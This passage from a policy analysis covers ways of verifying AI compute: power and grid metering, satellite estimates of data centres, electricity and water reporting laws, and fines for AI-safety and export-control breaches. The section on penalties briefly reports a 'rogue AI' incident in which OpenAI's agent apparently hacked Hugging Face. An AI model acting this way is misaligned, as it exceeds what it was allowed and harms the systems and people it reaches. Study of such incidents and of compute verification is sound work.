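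At that rate, 32,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. Errors in the recording of approved work are a more serious problem. An inspector would notice if the recording left out the idle chip, because the monitor then raised an alarm almost continuously during idle periods. But a corrupt recording could cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a fault.

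Kimpson also describes two earlier hardware studies. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring a chip's current. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chips' own sensors, but their detection rate fell to 43% when training was disguised in one particular way. The operator also controls those sensors, a problem that an outside meter is meant to avoid.

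Before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that identifying a chip's workload from its power consumption was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. They recommended tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The newer results are more encouraging about known sites, but none comes from a real facility whose operator was trying to cheat.

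### Finding undeclared sites through the grid

Metering known data centres does not help find unknown ones. A developer can also split a training run among many small sites that exchange results only occasionally. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether monitoring the American grid would reveal sites with as few as 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 is the largest that could stay unregistered under the international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed.

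Parshall assumes 1.6 kilowatts per chip including cooling, slightly more than the example above. A 16-chip site then draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households. That load would be hard to miss on a home's meter. On a business's meter, it can be recognized because it never stops. Average consumption divided by peak consumption is about 0.5 for a typical business, which closes at night, but nearly 1 for a site that trains around the clock.

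Few ordinary buildings have such a steady load. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a ratio above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, inspectors would have to rule out about 7,100 ordinary buildings, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

A utility can also compare meters at different levels of the grid. The power entering a neighbourhood's supply line should equal the sum of its customers' readings plus small losses, and a larger gap means someone is using unmetered power. On data from the Caltech campus, this comparison reduced the background noise to about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt site switching on would stand out even during the day.

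BC Hydro, the public utility of British Columbia, used such comparisons to find cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that a utility can find loads of this size, but an AI developer who pays for its electricity leaves no gap between the meter readings, so the utility has to rely on the size and steadiness of the load.

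The harder case is a small site inside a larger customer's premises, where normal consumption masks it. Parshall assumes that the customer must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could conceal 16 of them. Metering can narrow the search to these sites, but inspectors then have to visit them. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over two years would need about 131 such sites. The chance that *k* random visits find at least one is approximately

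1 − (1 − 131/235,000)<sup>k</sup>

which reaches 95% after about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections annually.

| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one | The same, in the worst case for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
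| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Smaller runs are much harder to find because they involve fewer sites. Once better training methods reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, inspectors will need roughly nine times as many visits to find a run that produces it. These numbers assume that inspectors always recognise the chips. If they missed them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

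Parshall makes a large omission by leaving out electricity that does not come from the grid. According to Cleanview, a company that collects data on energy projects, the Abilene site has gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. A grid meter does not record the power they supply, although turbines on that scale need permits and are visible from above. The study also assumes that the meter data are trustworthy, which is reasonable when a government is looking for domestic offenders but much less so when the suspect is a foreign government that controls its own grid.

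The closest examples of such metering come from utilities looking for stolen power, cannabis farms or cryptocurrency mines. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. The researchers discuss power metering of AI sites mainly as a tool for future agreements, and they cite no government that already enforces an AI rule this way.

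### Estimates from satellite images

An outsider with no access to the grid can still estimate the power of a large data centre from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and most large AI sites remove that heat with machines on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers identify the type of machine in satellite images, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

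power of computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the whole site's capacity, they multiply the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The formula for towers put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts of heat, and the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to about 212 megawatts. But a good estimate of cooling capacity can still lead to a poor estimate of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that each of the three finished buildings at the site has only 79 megawatts of computing equipment. The difference may be because Google installed more cooling than it normally needs.

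Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 45 megawatts of computing equipment, that means an estimate between about 32 and 63 megawatts. Larger mistakes happen when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the method does not work on them.

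Satellite images are also useful for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with official statements and found inconsistencies. It acknowledges an earlier objection by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. Images also cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

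Their great advantage is that they don't require permission from the owner or the owner's government. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, for example. But the database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 79%), and Epoch AI prioritizes large sites. Known companies own much of the rest, at sites Epoch AI has not yet examined, so the gap is not a measure of secret computing.

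Small data centres are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed every smaller one. A 1-megawatt data centre uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt data centre, which holds roughly 100 H100s, fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

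### Innocent sites that look the same

A site that uses enough electricity to be noticed may not be training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, most of which do many things besides training frontier models. Metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals can also have heavy, steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

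When violations are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 large data centres have a hidden training run, and inspectors take one five-minute recording at each centre. A detector that catches 96% of the runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would give about 5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. If combining a full day of recordings cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, inspectors could expect about 5 correct alarms and 1 false one.

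False alarms become a bigger problem as sites get smaller. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If 5 of 20,000 sites were violators, the same day-long test would produce about 20 false alarms. At 0.1 megawatts and below, the search also has to include the millions of American businesses with ordinary loads of similar size, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an AI site can't be identified from the outside by its power signature.

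Parshall's claim that a utility can find a site of 26 kilowatts seems to contradict this, but Parshall assumes much better access, with inspectors who can read the meters of every business in the country, compare them with the supply lines, and enter thousands of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten focus mainly on international agreements, where inspectors may have none of those powers. Under their assumptions, a country could not confidently rule out that a rival making a serious effort had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

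### Why water is a weaker signal

Water use is a much weaker indicator of computing than electricity use. Chips need power for every operation, but a building can remove their heat with or without evaporating water. A cooling tower evaporates water to carry heat away, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over a coil and uses little or no water.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of computing equipment in July 2025, when it relied on air-cooled chillers. By February 2026 the owner had disconnected or removed all the chillers and was using only cooling towers, but the estimates of compute and power had not changed. An inspector who judged the site by its water bill would probably have concluded that it had grown enormously. Project Blue's switch to low-water cooling in Tucson could lead the same inspector to underestimate that site's size.

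Water readings also cannot replace the fast power readings that reveal training. A cooling system holds a large volume of water and responds slowly to changes in heat, so a one-second pulse in power would not show up in water use. If an inspector knows a site's cooling design, a sudden rise in water use might be a reason to check the electricity meter, though a hot week could cause the same rise.

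## Mandatory reporting of data centres' electricity and water use

Most governments that ask data centres for figures are worried about electricity and water use, not secret training runs. A new site may need power lines that all electricity customers help pay for, or it may compete with a town for water in a dry summer. Yearly or monthly totals are often enough for planning but far too coarse to detect training.

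### What operators measure

Operators measure electricity in two ways. Annual use, in megawatt-hours, largely determines a site's emissions and its bill. Peak demand, in megawatts, determines how much equipment the utility has to build, even if the site reaches that peak on only a few days a year.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so the best possible value is 1. At a PUE of 1.3, 0.3 kilowatt-hours goes to cooling, lighting and losses for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

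Water withdrawn is everything a site takes from its source, while water consumed is the part that does not go back. A cooling tower that takes in 100 litres might evaporate 80 and send 20 to the sewer. The town's pipes have to deliver all 100 litres, but the river basin loses only 80 if the treatment plant returns the rest.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the usual version, which counts water consumed. The EU and New Jersey instead count water taken in. The tower above would have a 25% higher WUE under their version, so comparing figures from different places can easily mislead.

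Annual figures also don't show water use on the days that matter most to a water utility. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when residents also use more. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists 17 state bills as of March, and only eight mention peak or maximum use.

These measures usually exclude indirect water, which power stations use to generate the site's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that this averaged about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for American data centres in 2023. Much of that is probably evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

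### How one measure can improve while another gets worse

Suppose a site's computers draw 50 megawatts on average, which comes to 438 gigawatt-hours a year. The operator can choose cooling towers or air-cooled chillers, and the chillers need more electricity. The scores in this example are invented but plausible. The letters are the classes in the EU's new rating scheme, which run from A (best) to G.

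| | Cooling towers | Air-cooled chillers |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.15 (A) | 1.35 (C) |
| Electricity for the whole site | 504 GWh | 591 GWh |
| Water usage effectiveness | 1.2 litres per kWh (G) | 0.05 litres per kWh (A) |
| Water used on site | 526 million litres | 22 million litres |
| Indirect water, at 4.5 litres per kWh | 2,267 million litres | 2,661 million litres |
| Total water | 2,793 million litres | 2,683 million litres |

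Switching to chillers cuts the site's own water use by 96% but its total water use by only 4%, and it raises electricity use by 17%. The outcome depends on the grid. If *g* is the number of litres that power stations use per kilowatt-hour, the switch saves water overall only when

g < (1.2 − 0.05) / (1.35 − 1.15) = 5.75

With wind and solar power, *g* is close to zero, so nearly all of the saving is real. Location also matters, because people in a dry city may be happy to accept more evaporation at a power station beside a large river.

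PUE can also get worse when an operator saves electricity. If the operator of the first site buys better servers that do the same work with 350 gigawatt-hours, and the cooling and other overhead stays the same, total use falls by 17%. But PUE rises from 1.15 to 1.19, and the site drops from class A to class B. PUE doesn't measure a site's total consumption, so a huge site can have an excellent score and still drain the local supply.

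### How much electricity and water AI uses

The world's data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). It cites projections of 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals cover all data centre uses, including video streaming and office software.

The electricity used by AI alone can be roughly estimated from the number of chips sold, which is about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022. At real sites, each draws 0.8 to 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so if all of them ran continuously they would use 140 to 245 terawatt-hours a year. Actual use is probably lower because some of these chips are idle or still in boxes.

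The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that US data centres directly used 17 billion gallons (64 billion litres) of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. Lawrence Berkeley's estimate of indirect use is about 12 times larger. The Congressional Research Service also puts direct use at about 2% of US water consumption, which looks like a mistake. Americans withdrew about 322 billion gallons a day in 2015, so 17 billion gallons is little more than an hour of national withdrawals.

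Data centres strain local resources. A 100-megawatt data centre may directly consume as much water as 2,600 households, which would have little effect on a big city's supply but a noticeable effect on a small town's.

Estimates of water use by AI alone are much less certain. Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam put the figure for 2025 at between 313 and 765 billion litres, including indirect use. De Vries-Gao relies mostly on aggregated data because companies publish little about individual sites, one of the gaps that reporting laws could fill.

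### Who has to report

Two of the rules in this table are European and in force, one is a state law, and the last is only a bill.

| | EU data-centre database | EU AI Act | New Jersey law | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Developers of general-purpose AI models, with an exemption for many open-source ones | Every data centre, except those mainly for a healthcare provider's own use | Sites with a peak demand of at least 25 MW |
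| What | Energy, water, waste heat and other indicators, yearly | Energy used by the model | Energy, total and peak daily water, water sources and backup power, every six months | Monthly energy and water, plus forecasts for five years, yearly |
| To whom | The EU database, in some countries through national authorities | The Commission or national authorities, on request | The Board of Public Utilities | The state, or three federal agencies if the state has no programme |
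| What the public sees | National totals; a label for each site from 2027 | Nothing | Each site's report, on one reading of the law | Regional totals |
| Failure to report | Penalties left to member states | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No penalty in the bill as introduced | $20,000 a day, in some cases |

### The EU's database

The Commission's first technical report, in June 2025, covered about 770 data centres, or 36% of those that had to report. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly, the database had reliable figures for about 29% of the data centres that had to report.

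Governments caused part of this failure. Operators need an identification number from their national authority before they can file, and in September 2024 the authorities still had no way to issue one. Dietrich (2024) wrote in *EED reporting limps out of the gate* that the Commission and most member states were therefore not enforcing the original deadline. The exceptions were Germany and the Netherlands, which already had their own laws.

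Other gaps will be harder to close. Many sites are colocation centres, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the tenants bring their own computers. Some tenants refused to give their landlords the data. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises the industry, also found that some companies with their own data centres were unknown to the EU. It estimated that a reliable database could take two to three years.

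The public cannot look up an individual site's figures, because the 2024 regulation classes them as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner traced this clause to Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, which had both proposed it early that year. The Commission adopted their wording almost word for word. It replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The earlier draft did provide for publishing only totals, but the new clause also blocks freedom-of-information requests.

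Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause may breach EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Commission officials reportedly fear that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. That could happen, but nearly two-thirds were not reporting even when promised secrecy.

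The new rating scheme would make a little of the database public. The Commission sent it to the Parliament and the member states in September 2026 for two months of scrutiny. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, under which every site that must report would get a public label by 15 August 2027. The label would show the site's PUE and WUE classes, its energy source and its readiness to reuse waste heat. Linklaters does not list total electricity or water use among the label's contents, so residents might learn a nearby site's water efficiency class but not how many litres it uses.

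A label does not require data centres to improve. The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027. But it also wants EU data centre capacity to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported that in November a leaked draft of another EU measure contained no new compulsory green commitments.

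### The AI Act's figure for each model

The AI Act requires energy reporting for each model rather than each data centre. A developer must record the model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation and provide this to the Commission on request. The Act does not require a figure for water use.

A developer that doesn't know the energy use may estimate it from the amount of compute. The estimate can be far off, because newer chips need much less electricity for the same work.

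The documentation form in the EU's code of practice requires developers to report the energy used to train a model. For answering questions, it requires only the amount of computation used in a standard test, because the energy depends on whose hardware runs the model. The form therefore leaves out a large part of total energy use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion questions a day would use 88 gigawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the 97 gigawatt-hours that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use on H100s. Long tasks by AI agents use far more energy per request.

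### New Jersey's veto and its law

In 2025, New Jersey's legislature first passed a reporting bill, which would have required data centres to file every quarter and the results to be published. Governor Phil Murphy sent it back in October with changes that would have turned it into a one-off study. In his veto message, he cited security and "potentially proprietary information" and asked that all figures be kept confidential unless officials combined data from at least five sites (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Senate Bill No. 4293*, 2025).

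Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a stronger law on 27 August 2026. Sites at least a year old had three months, until 27 November, to file their first reports. *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (McKillop and McGowan, 2026) states that the utilities board must post each report on its website within 30 days. The reporting requirement lasts three years, after which the board decides whether to make it permanent.

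In *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law*, Nieto-Munoz (2026) reported instead that the state would only summarise the data for the public. The confusion may come from the drafting of the bill. As introduced, New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026) has a paragraph that requires the board to publish the reports and then makes information submitted under "this subsection" confidential, without making clear which information that is. The first publications, due by late December, should show how the board has interpreted it.

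Sites that receive state subsidies must also report their power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE), which the board must keep confidential. McKillop and McGowan consider this confidentiality pointless because the public reports include total energy, computing energy and total water, from which anyone can calculate both ratios.

Some environmental groups welcomed the law as a first step. But Ben Dziobek of the Climate Revolution Action Network objected that companies submit their own numbers without an independent audit and that the law does not limit how much electricity and water they use (Knapp, 2026, *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more*). The lack of an audit is the more serious flaw in a reporting law. Utilities already have meter readings for most of this electricity and water, so the board could check the reports cheaply.

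### The federal bill and its daily fine

U.S. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* in March 2026, and it was still in committee in June. Under the bill, local governments could request a site's report, which would help a town negotiating over an expansion, but the public would get only regional totals. Developers would also have to report the expected electricity and water use of large new sites.

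The fine of $20,000 a day applies only to an operator that negligently fails to report to the federal agencies. Operators report to those agencies only in states without a programme of their own. A state with a programme may impose fines but doesn't have to. A state could therefore spare its data centres the federal fine by collecting the required information itself, even if it never punished an operator for failing to report.

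The fine is small for a large company. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a site that draws 25 megawatts around the clock uses $48,000 of electricity a day, so the fine would add 42%. At 100 megawatts, the daily bill is $192,000 and the fine would add about 10%. At 1,000 megawatts, the bill is $1.92 million, and the operator could treat the fine as a 1% rise in the price of electricity.

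A company can avoid the fine by filling in a form, without using less electricity. A year of fines would cost $7.3 million, surely much more than the staff time needed to compile figures the company already has. Only a company that valued secrecy very highly would prefer to pay.

### Trade secrets and security

The industry's best argument against mandatory reporting is that the figures reveal its business plans. A rival can estimate how many chips a site has from how much electricity its computers use, and several years of reports would show how fast the site is growing. Landmark Chambers' *The EU data centre regulation* quotes Microsoft's objection to the release of raw data on electricity and data traffic. Microsoft feared that competitors and campaign groups would request the data.

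The argument is stronger for data traffic, which outsiders cannot observe, than for electricity use, which Epoch AI already estimates for large sites from satellite images. The Commission has since proposed dropping the traffic figures from its list, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. Publishing electricity figures after a year's delay would make them less useful to competitors and do little harm to most planning.

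*States push to end secrecy over data center water use* (Willson, 2025) quotes a warning from Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, that published information could make data centres targets for attack. It also quotes complaints from planners that they only sometimes learn about a project's water use. A saboteur gains little from knowing how many litres a building used last year, and its location is rarely secret. Details of backup generators and water connections are more sensitive, and New Jersey could reasonably withhold them while publishing the totals.

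Diorio also called it unfair to single out one industry, but New Jersey's existing rules favoured data centres. Commercial buildings over 25,000 square feet already had to report their energy and water use, while data centres were typically not covered. Murphy made this point even while vetoing the bill. It also weakens the claim by NJBIA, the state's business lobby, in its *Data Center Veto Letter* (2025) that data centres already complied with stringent reporting requirements.

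NJBIA also warned that companies would move to states such as Pennsylvania. They might, but an operator choosing a site probably cares more about the price of power and how soon it can get a connection. The letter's evidence that data centres are efficient is out of date because it predates the AI boom. Between 2010 and 2018, their computing grew by 550% and their energy use by only 6%.

The Dalles, a town in Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper but gave up in 2022. The released records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the town's water. Google has since published water figures for individual sites, which suggests that keeping them secret had little commercial value.

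### What companies publish voluntarily

Voluntary reports are hard to compare because each company decides what to count. Google reported 0.26 millilitres of water for a typical Gemini question. Mistral, a French developer, reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about a page, over 170 times as much. Google counted the water its data centres consume for cooling, while the life-cycle analysis Mistral commissioned also covers water used further up the supply chain, so the ratio does not show how much more water Mistral's models use.

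A company can also choose the measure that makes it look better. A fast-growing company may publish litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which can fall every year while its total use rises. Even a company that wants to be open may not be able to make its partners disclose. Utilities often sign non-disclosure agreements with data centres that stop them from telling the public how much water the centres take.

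Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. It publishes a good deal about its own operations, but its proposal for the EU database protected every operator, including those that publish nothing. The main advantage of a mandate over voluntary reports is that everyone must use the same definition and bad performers cannot opt out.

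### Whether reporting reduces use

The reporting laws are too new, and compliance too patchy, for a good comparison of data centres before and after the laws took effect. The closest evidence comes from laws that make the owners of large buildings publish their energy use, and from rules on companies' carbon emissions.

Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls (2015) studied office buildings in Austin, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, some of the first American cities to adopt such laws. They found that spending on utilities fell by about 3% after the laws, relative to similar offices in other cities. Their figures came from property investors' accounts, which included data from before the laws. Ting Meng, David Hsu and Albert Han (2017) found larger savings in New York, with energy use per square foot 6% lower after three years and 14% lower after four. The smaller estimate seems more reliable,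 because city data on most buildings begin only when the law forces owners to report.

Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) examined a British rule that has required listed companies to state their carbon emissions in their annual reports since 2013. The companies' emissions fell by about 8% compared with those of similar European companies. Emissions from the companies' plants were already public in the EU's carbon-trading records, so the effect must have come from putting the numbers where investors and directors would see them. Sorabh Tomar (2023) found a similar fall, 7.9%, at American plants after the government began publishing their emissions, and suggested that managers had started comparing their plants with others.

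If data centres responded equally well, the benefit would be small compared with their growth. The planned rise in EU capacity from 12 to 28 gigawatts is about 18% a year, so a one-off saving of 8% would offset roughly six months of that growth.

Reporting may well save less electricity in data centres than it did in offices. An office owner who had never examined the energy bill could find easy savings after the first report, but data-centre operators already watch electricity closely because it is one of their largest costs, as NJBIA pointed out in its letter. Reporting is more promising for water, which is usually cheap, so operators have had less reason to economise.

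Reporting may help more by giving other people figures they can act on. Texas's state water plan does not account for the growth of data centres, which one research centre expects to raise the state's water use by 3% by 2030. With reliable figures, a planner could refuse a connection, require recycled water, or charge more for use on hot days. New Jersey created a separate electricity rate for data centres in July 2026, and accurate reports should make it easier to set that rate fairly.

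### xAI's turbines in Mississippi

Outsiders sometimes discover what an operator has not reported. xAI, the developer of Grok, parked 27 gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a nearby data centre. *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* (Simon, 2026) describes how journalists from the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant in late January and saw hot exhausts, which showed that unpermitted turbines were running. Less than two weeks before the flight, the US Environmental Protection Agency had reaffirmed that operators need a state permit before running such turbines.

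The footage is strong evidence that the turbines were running, though it cannot show how much pollution they emitted. Detection did not quickly lead to punishment, because Mississippi's regulator held that turbines mounted on trailers did not need a permit. Private groups can also sue under the Clean Air Act, and in February the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue.

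Something similar had happened across the state line in Memphis, where in 2025 an environmental law group used thermal images to show that xAI was running more than 30 turbines without permits. That July the county gave the company a permit for 15 turbines.

New Jersey's law would require an operator to list its on-site power supplies and their permit details, so a missing permit would be visible on the form. The federal bill would require the operator to state how it generates its own power, but not whether it has a permit. Under either measure, journalists would not need a drone to find on-site generation, but a regulator that doesn't think a permit is necessary would have no more reason to act.

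## Fines: their size, the chance of being caught, and deterrence

A company that is thinking of breaking a rule has to consider how likely a penalty is as well as how large it would be. The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of this decision in 1968. A company that cares only about its average profit, which economists call risk-neutral, complies with a rule when

p × F ≥ G

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach. The product p × F is the expected penalty. In the model, a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters exactly as much as a 1% chance of a $100 million fine.

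### A worked example

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that annual rate of $68 billion, the EU AI Act's limit of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of about $2.04 billion. Suppose the company could gain $500 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model before its rivals. Even with the maximum fine, skipping the test would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught and fined was above 500/2,040, or about 25%.

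In practice p would have to be higher. If the European Commission usually imposed half the maximum fine, the company would need to expect a 49% chance of punishment. Delay also raises the necessary p. If the company earns 10% a year on its money and pays the full fine five years later, the fine costs it only $1.27 billion in today's terms, and the necessary p rises to 39%.

The probability of punishment, p, is also the product of several other probabilities. If the Commission has a 60% chance of discovering the breach, a 50% chance of then deciding on a fine and a 70% chance of successfully defending the fine in court, p is 21%, and the company in the example skips the test.

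The AI Act bases the limit on a fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which matters a great deal for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic earned only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of $5.6 billion a year. If its turnover for the whole of 2025 was near that, the limit for a fine imposed in 2026 would be about $168 million, and a company that gained $500 million from a breach would profit even if it were certain to be fined. The limit would be much higher for a fine imposed in 2027, provided the Commission uses the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases. Slow enforcement may therefore threaten a fast-growing company with a larger fine, although the company can also hope that a long case will never finish.

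A flat fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion a year. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the expected fine is $250,000, so it deters only breaches worth less than that to the company.

### Maximum penalties in current law

| Law | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
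| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US export controls, civil | About $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction | In force |
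| US export controls, criminal | $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force |

The AI Act's highest tier of fines covers practices such as manipulating people in harmful ways and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calculates that the Act's 3% limit for general-purpose models would come to more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph also describes a lower limit of 1% for developers that refuse to hand over information or give access to a model, but Article 101 of the Act puts those refusals under the same 3% limit as other breaches. The difference matters because a developer with something serious to hide would do better to refuse if the maximum fine for refusing were only a third as large.

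Developers cannot yet be fined over some older models. They have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), large developers face fines if they fail to publish a safety plan, break their own plan, make false statements about risk or fail to report a serious incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of $10 million and $30 million, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

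Fines of this size can hardly deter a leading developer unless a court counts many separate violations. To take away a gain of $500 million, California would have to prove 500 violations. The state laws depend more on embarrassment and on published plans that customers, journalists and investors can hold the company to.

A fine also requires a breach of the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agent. The likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader law, SB 1047, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

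### Export-control penalties

The maximum civil penalty for breaking US export controls grows with the value of the deal, so unlike a flat fine, it does not become trivial for large shipments. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million. The gain is $50 million and the maximum fine is $200 million, so smuggling is profitable on average unless the chance of being fined is above 25%. Epoch AI assumed a 25% detection rate for chip smuggling, and not every detected smuggler is fined. If the servers sell for twice their original price, the chance of a fine would have to be above 50% to make smuggling unprofitable.

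In testimony to Congress, the US Department of Commerce (2026) called the penalties "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The official who testified contrasted them with the limit of about $1.2 million per violation for illegal arms exports, according to Lokmat Times. That difference matters more for breaches that involve little or no money, such as sending a technical file to the wrong person, than for chip sales, because a fine of twice the value of a large server order would be far more than $1.2 million.

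Actual penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the BIS annual report. One case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* that officials have meanwhile cut back on training companies to comply, and that pending bills could raise the maximum penalty further.

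In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, or $144 million. If Bosch made a 20% profit on the sales, it gained $14.4 million. A $36 million fine would then deter such sales only if the chance of punishment were at least 40%, while the maximum fine would deter them at 10%.

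The threat of prison changes a manager's incentives because the company cannot serve the sentence for them. Criminal penalties also apply to foreigners. ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) explains that a company with no American factory or staff can commit a crime by selling foreign-made goods covered by export controls. The government must show that the breach was wilful and take the defendant into custody, which is difficult if the smuggler lives in China.

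### The chance of being caught in Europe

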